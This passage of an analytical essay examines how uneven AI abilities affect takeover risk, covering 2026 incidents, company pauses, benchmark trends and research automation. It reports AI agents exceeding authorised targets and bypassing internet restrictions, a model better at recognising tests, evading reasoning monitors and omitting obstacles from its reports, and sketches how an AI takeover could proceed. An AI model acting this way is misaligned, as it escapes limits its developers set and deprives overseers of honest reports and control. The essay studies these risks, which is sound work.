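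None of these studies measured how much misbehaviour remained undetected, which would require counting failures that nobody has seen. Researchers could get closer by secretly giving a model a known fault, training it by the usual methods and checking whether the fault had gone or had only stopped appearing in tests. The weaker systems that Goertzel suggests experimenting on would suit this test well, because they could do little harm if the training failed.

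Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident is the clearest attempt to check whether the cause of a real incident was gone. The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they still failed often in a situation that their developer knew about. They could behave better or worse in situations nobody has thought to recreate.

### How companies and governments responded in 2026

AI companies did stop some of their work after the incidents. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving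 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The August pause did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the same pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. That is a stricter condition than a fixed two weeks, although OpenAI decides when it has met it.

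In the most encouraging case, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company treated the fault as a problem with the model's behaviour. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the release alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had corrected the fault or only trained the model to pass the tests.

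The incidents' effect on the wider political response is harder to judge. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators within AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. But Amodei also wrote that AI had started to improve itself across the industry, which would have been a reason to slow down even if no agent had attacked anyone.

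The US Federal Trade Commission began investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). The investigation became public at the end of September, so it could easily be mistaken for a reaction to the summer's incidents. Those incidents may have given the investigators more to look at, but they can't have been the original reason for the investigation.

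On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The accord followed the incidents, but it also followed Amodei's essay and months of rapid progress in AI, so the timing doesn't show what prompted it. It is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that found its promises too expensive could break them, and the pressure to do so would be greatest when a competitor was about to release something better.

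In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). An office like this could speed up the response to a later incident, because somebody would already be responsible for responding. The office would still depend on companies to notice the incident and report what their agents had done.

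The companies kept competing throughout. In late September, Hof found no slowdown that might give people time to work out how to deal with rogue agents. That week, OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models on the same day, and SpaceXAI and Xiaomi had also released models. A company that pauses loses money and customers, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else, so each company has a reason to keep its pause short.

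Security firms responded faster than governments. Hof lists products that monitor agents, shut them down or undo their changes, and more kept appearing. These products could prevent a lot of damage from reckless agents. But they would contain an agent without changing its inclinations, so a company that relied on them would see fewer incidents even if its next model were no safer.

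## Whether the gaps will close before AI becomes dangerous

People can learn from the failures of flawed AI only while it is still flawed. How long they have to do so depends more on the order in which AI gains its abilities than on whether it eventually gains them all. For example, two AI systems might both be able to hack expertly and follow a long plan by 2035. If the first learned to hack in 2027 but couldn't follow a long plan until 2035, people would have seen eight years of break-ins by agents that lost track of what they were doing. If the second learned to plan in 2027 and to hack only in 2035, it may have given nobody a reason to worry before it could do both.

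Toner warns against extending a steady trend to its end point and ignoring what happens on the way. She thinks the order of events matters because it affects who holds power at each stage and who can respond. She also expects that people will be able to scale up some abilities much further than others. A company might multiply its use of one ability by 100,000 while still struggling to get another to work at all. Even so, Toner thinks that uneven AI could be very disruptive in the short run and could surpass people at most or all things in the long run.

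### Why some weaknesses might last

Toner gives four reasons to expect lasting unevenness, one of which is that some results are hard to check. Developers improve a model by rewarding good answers, which works best when a computer can tell whether an answer is good. That is why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. Nobody can score a business strategy until years later. Even a plan for a child's summer camps is hard to score, because it depends on dates, reviews and where the child's friends are going.

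Some work also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model, but one of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown, who manages research grants, has to work with several awkward websites and partly outdated guidance. She also has to know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with them. An AI system that learned all this would probably have to start again at the next university.

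AI systems also have more trouble when someone is trying to make them fail. Nobody does this when scientists use AI in their own research, but an agent that reads the open web may encounter instructions planted to hijack it, and a military system faces an enemy with good reason to deceive it.

The last reason is physical work. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds a part in a machine shop, finds it doesn't quite work, and builds another. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, so by a common definition the advice is purely cognitive work. But the advice draws on 40 or 50 years of handling equipment. Robots can already do some kinds of materials research, but not this kind.

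All four reasons apply to a takeover. An AI might not find out for months whether an accomplice is loyal, and most of what it needs to know about that person isn't written down. Its opponents would try to mislead it, and somebody would eventually have to run the machinery. Hacking is the main exception, because an attacker usually learns at once whether an attack has worked. If Toner is right, AI may stay much better at breaking into a computer than at holding a conspiracy together. She says these weaknesses will probably take longer to fix, but she doesn't claim that any of them is permanent.

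Training methods could also affect how uneven a model is. Morris and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for answers a computer can check may further strengthen what they already do best, while more varied training text may make their abilities more even. They expect unevenness to last, but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever skills it lacked.

### Why they might close

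In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected the growth in computing power forward. Toner describes a version of his chart that compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school student and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then continues the line up to an automated AI researcher. She considers it the clearest example of someone expecting unevenness to disappear.

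School ages are a poor scale for AI because a child's abilities grow roughly together. In 2024, the best models could answer about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice, a combination that doesn't match any age.

The writer Tomas Pueyo accepts that AI is uneven but expects this to stop mattering. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the Boston Consulting Group study, discusses a sketch in which human ability hardly changes while AI's jagged frontier keeps growing. Eventually AI is better than any person at both mathematics and running a vending machine, even though it is still worse at the vending machine than at mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes the same expectation and mentions chess, where AI became so strong that human help was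 a hindrance.

If Pueyo is right, people shouldn't wait for the last weakness to disappear before they start to worry. Suppose an AI's abilities are spread evenly from two standard deviations below human experts to four above, and all of them rise by one standard deviation a year. Its weakest ability reaches expert level after two years. By then, its average is three standard deviations above the experts and its best is six above. Coey therefore calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator.

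Coey also questions whether people have a lasting advantage in abilities that natural selection spent a long time refining, such as perception and social sense. AI has steadily caught up with people at recognising faces, producing language and understanding what others think, all of which evolution rewarded. Coey sees no reason why the judgement scientists rely on should be different.

Mollick thinks Pueyo's sketch leaves out how much a single weakness can hold an AI system back. In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with careful prompting and support, took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical research. The same work would have taken people about 12 years in total. The AI screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data.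 Although these limits caused less than 1% of the errors, they meant the process still needed a human expert.

Other bottlenecks have nothing to do with AI's abilities. AI can suggest drugs faster, but researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait to see what happens to them.

Mollick's argument also explains why a weakness could disappear suddenly. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole technical system. AI companies concentrate on such problems, and once they solve one, everything that depended on it can advance together. For example, models had been able to summarise the material for a presentation for more than a year, but they made the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. The quality jumped when Google's image generator became good enough to draw each slide as a picture.

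The Cochrane example is already out of date. Agents in 2026 can easily send email, and in AISI's tests Mythos 5 contacted strangers without being asked. GPT-4.1's limitation seems to have come from its tools, and better tools can remove such a limitation very quickly.

A weakness that currently protects people could also be a reverse salient, a lagging component that holds back the rest of a system. Memory and long-term coherence are among the things a takeover plan most needs and current AI most lacks. Companies also need them for agents that can do a whole job, so developers have a strong reason to work on them.

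### How far abilities rise together

If a single underlying ability drove all of an AI's skills, any general improvement would raise the weak ones too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has looked for such an ability in models' test results. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and tests on one scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

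Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

A single measure of general capability predicts models' benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* combined 39 benchmarks and found that one component captured about half of the variation in scores. Human test scores show a similar pattern. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

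A second, much weaker component separated models that were good at acting as agents from models that were better at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models furthest towards the agent end were all versions of Claude, which explains the title.

Epoch AI also checked whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. (One passage of Epoch's text swaps these two figures.)

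Much of this agreement may come from the passage of time. Among children aged 2 to 16, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, some of Epoch's data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer model would score higher on almost any test. Epoch acknowledges this limitation.

A high correlation also doesn't mean a gap is closing. If three successive models score 50%, 70% and 90% in mathematics and 5%, 6% and 7% at running a shop, the scores in the two areas correlate perfectly, but the gap grows from 45 points to 83.

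Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all tasks, so a developer that raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Test scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

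The difference matters for a takeover because no company trains its models to deceive a hostile government. In a deep world, AI would gain that skill along with the others, even if nobody wanted it to. In a contingent world, it would probably lack the skill unless developers had trained it in something similar, such as negotiation. But it could still become good at anything that developers can train and customers will pay for.

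A single scale works badly for comparing models with people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. In late August 2026, researchers split the scale into four skills and compared models with several groups of people. The best models beat every group on scientific knowledge and roughly matched skilled generalists on long agentic tasks. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

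If the trends continued, models would overtake committees of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027 and the top human performers on puzzles by mid-2028. These dates are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of a test with a model or human group, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently enough to move the dates by months or years. The measure of agentic skill also rewards breadth of knowledge more than scientific ability.

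### The record up to December 2026

*ARC-AGI-3* is a set of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that runs the model and determines what it can carry forward from earlier moves. This harness is the fairest basis for comparing companies. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context (EconoTimes, 2026). The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% reflects the setup rather than further progress.

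The setup had already affected scores in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history to make room for more. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's. Part of what looked like an inability to solve puzzles was a lack of memory, which OpenAI reduced without training a new model. A safety case that relied on the low score would have failed as soon as somebody changed the software.

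Progress in mathematics was just as dramatic. On *FrontierMath* Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%, or 42 problems out of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected the benchmark between those dates, and it originally had 50 problems at this level, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

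The rise in the *FrontierMath* score shows AI getting better at something it was already good at, since hardly anyone can solve those problems. *ARC-AGI-3* is better evidence that gaps close, because people found the games manageable and AI had almost completely failed at them. However, a computer can check the results of both tests, and Toner would expect fast progress on such tests.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | How comparable they are |
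|---|---|---|---|
| *ARC-AGI-3*, standard harness | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | ARC Prize's like-for-like measure |
| *FrontierMath* Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Epoch corrected the problems in between |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, partial credit | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI's own figures |
| Going beyond the authorised target in a hacking test | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI's own test |
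| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic's own measure, with ratings by its models |

Tests can also make a model look more even than it is, because scores can't exceed 100%. A model with perfect scores on the two tests that Morris and colleagues used would have a jaggedness index of 0.47, compared with 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, even if its mathematics was far more advanced than the tests could measure.

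Work that is harder to check has improved more slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reports that the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional assignments and 6.2 points higher on consulting, finance and design projects. These are useful gains for such a short time, although points on different tests aren't equivalent.

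In Sana Labs' interview *Ethan Mollick*, Mollick says the frontier of AI's abilities mostly expands steadily, but changed shape suddenly when models learned to reason before answering. He still finds AI terrible at long fiction, which it fills with clichés and plots where nothing bad happens.

Some abilities get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks. But in *AI #197*, published in December, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the new Astra had become more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. This is one experienced user's opinion, but it fits the idea that improving one ability doesn't automatically improve the rest.

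Recklessness is the most worrying example. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the same fault. The company may have tested GPT-6.1 in harder situations, but either way, GPT-6 Astra's perfect score in September did not mean that the weakness had gone for good.

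New strengths can be just as hard to foresee. In December, US security agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. Mowshowitz, who was still waiting for a clearer picture of what had happened, warned that AI will gain abilities in ways people have not anticipated.

### How much AI research AI does

Whether AI will repair its own weaknesses depends on how much it speeds up research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, although people still supervise that work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind that figure. The company has found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

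These two findings are compatible. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes at most

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. For 26%, that is only 1.35 times. AI would have to take over half of the work to double the pace, two-thirds to triple it, and 90% to make it ten times as fast. The formula leaves out any help that AI gives with the work people lead, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, because the work that Claude leads still takes time.

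The formula also implies that the biggest acceleration would come late. Automating the first 26% of the work adds about a third to the pace, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. In work published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that the risk is 20 times as high from AI that speeds up AI research tenfold as from AI that speeds it up threefold. Under the formula, a tenfold speedup requires automating nine-tenths of the work, and a threefold speedup requires automating two-thirds.

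Ramez Naam doubts that AI is close to either. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though benchmark scores rose sharply over the same period. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests one reason, since their agents did all the engineering but could not produce research that the graders would accept. Benchmarks give a model an already defined problem, so they don't test whether it can decide which problem is worth solving, as researchers must.

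OpenAI's rating of its newest model is harder to reconcile with a flat trend. The company's safety report rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. No model OpenAI had previously released to the public had reached that level. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating means the model has crossed a threshold in OpenAI's safety rules, but it doesn't show how much faster research has become.

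So far, there is no clear evidence that AI research is fast enough to repair every other weakness. This is only weakly reassuring, because the formula predicts little visible acceleration at this stage even if much more is coming.

### Two orders of arrival

Two of the missing abilities are especially important. Research automation would speed up progress on everything else, and long-horizon coherence would let an AI carry out a plan. How long people have to study flawed systems depends heavily on which ability arrives first.

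To see why, suppose the first of the two needs one more year of research at today's pace and the second needs another five after that. Suppose also that automated research then goes either twice or ten times as fast.

| | Research automation first, 10 times as fast | Research automation first, twice as fast | Coherence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until agents can keep to a long plan | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 1 year |
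| Time with one ability but not the other | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Time until AI has both | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 6 years |

If research automation comes first, agents that do brilliant work and then lose track of the task would be common at first. They would often give themselves away, and people could learn a lot from them. But at ten times the current pace of research, this stage would last only six months, and one of Anthropic's incidents in 2026 went undiscovered for about seven months. The flawed agents would also be helping to build their successors, so an error or a hidden preference could end up in the next model before anyone traced it.

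A tenfold acceleration may be unrealistic for this weakness. Developers have to let an agent run for a month to find out whether it can stay coherent for a month of its own working time. They can run thousands of copies at once, but they still have to wait for the results before choosing the next change. Mollick's bottlenecks would slow automated research the way the need for patients slows a drug trial.

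If coherence comes first, people would have five years with agents that can keep to a plan but can't greatly accelerate research. Developers could test each model for months, and governments would have time to respond to the results. But the clumsiest failures would stop after the first year, and a misaligned agent that can keep to a plan can also keep up a pretense, so it might behave well for all five years. Companies would meanwhile give these dependable agents more access, and a takeover that relied on large numbers of AIs and existing technology, like the one Karnofsky describes, could happen before research is automated.

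AI's current strengths and weaknesses suggest that it will automate research before it can work coherently over long periods, at least where a computer can check the results. It is already strong at coding but weak at long tasks. But research that depends on judgement may also require long-term coherence, because a scientist has to remember why last month's idea failed. In that case, the two abilities might arrive close together.

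Flaws could also become harder to observe before they are fixed. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A model can do all of this without being able to run a month-long operation. If these trends continue, AI could remain flawed for years while researchers see fewer of its flaws each year.

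In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt predicts that serious hidden misalignment will become plausible well before AI is capable enough, and has enough access, to make the overall risk high, so he expects some warning. He is less confident of this if AI's reasoning stays readable, because misalignment might then become plausible only once AI is already very capable. But he thinks the total risk would be much lower in that case.

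Developers can influence the order, since they choose what to train. Toner argues that because progress is uneven, people should push now to use AI for safety research and for defence against cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that these uses are among AI's strengths when the dangerous abilities arrive. If progress were even, she argues, it might make sense to wait for better AI. Safety research will be hard to automate if its results are hard to check. In the example with research automation first, AI might make general research ten times as fast but safety research only twice as fast. The six months before agents became coherent would then bring five years' worth of general progress at today's pace, but only one year's worth of safety progress.
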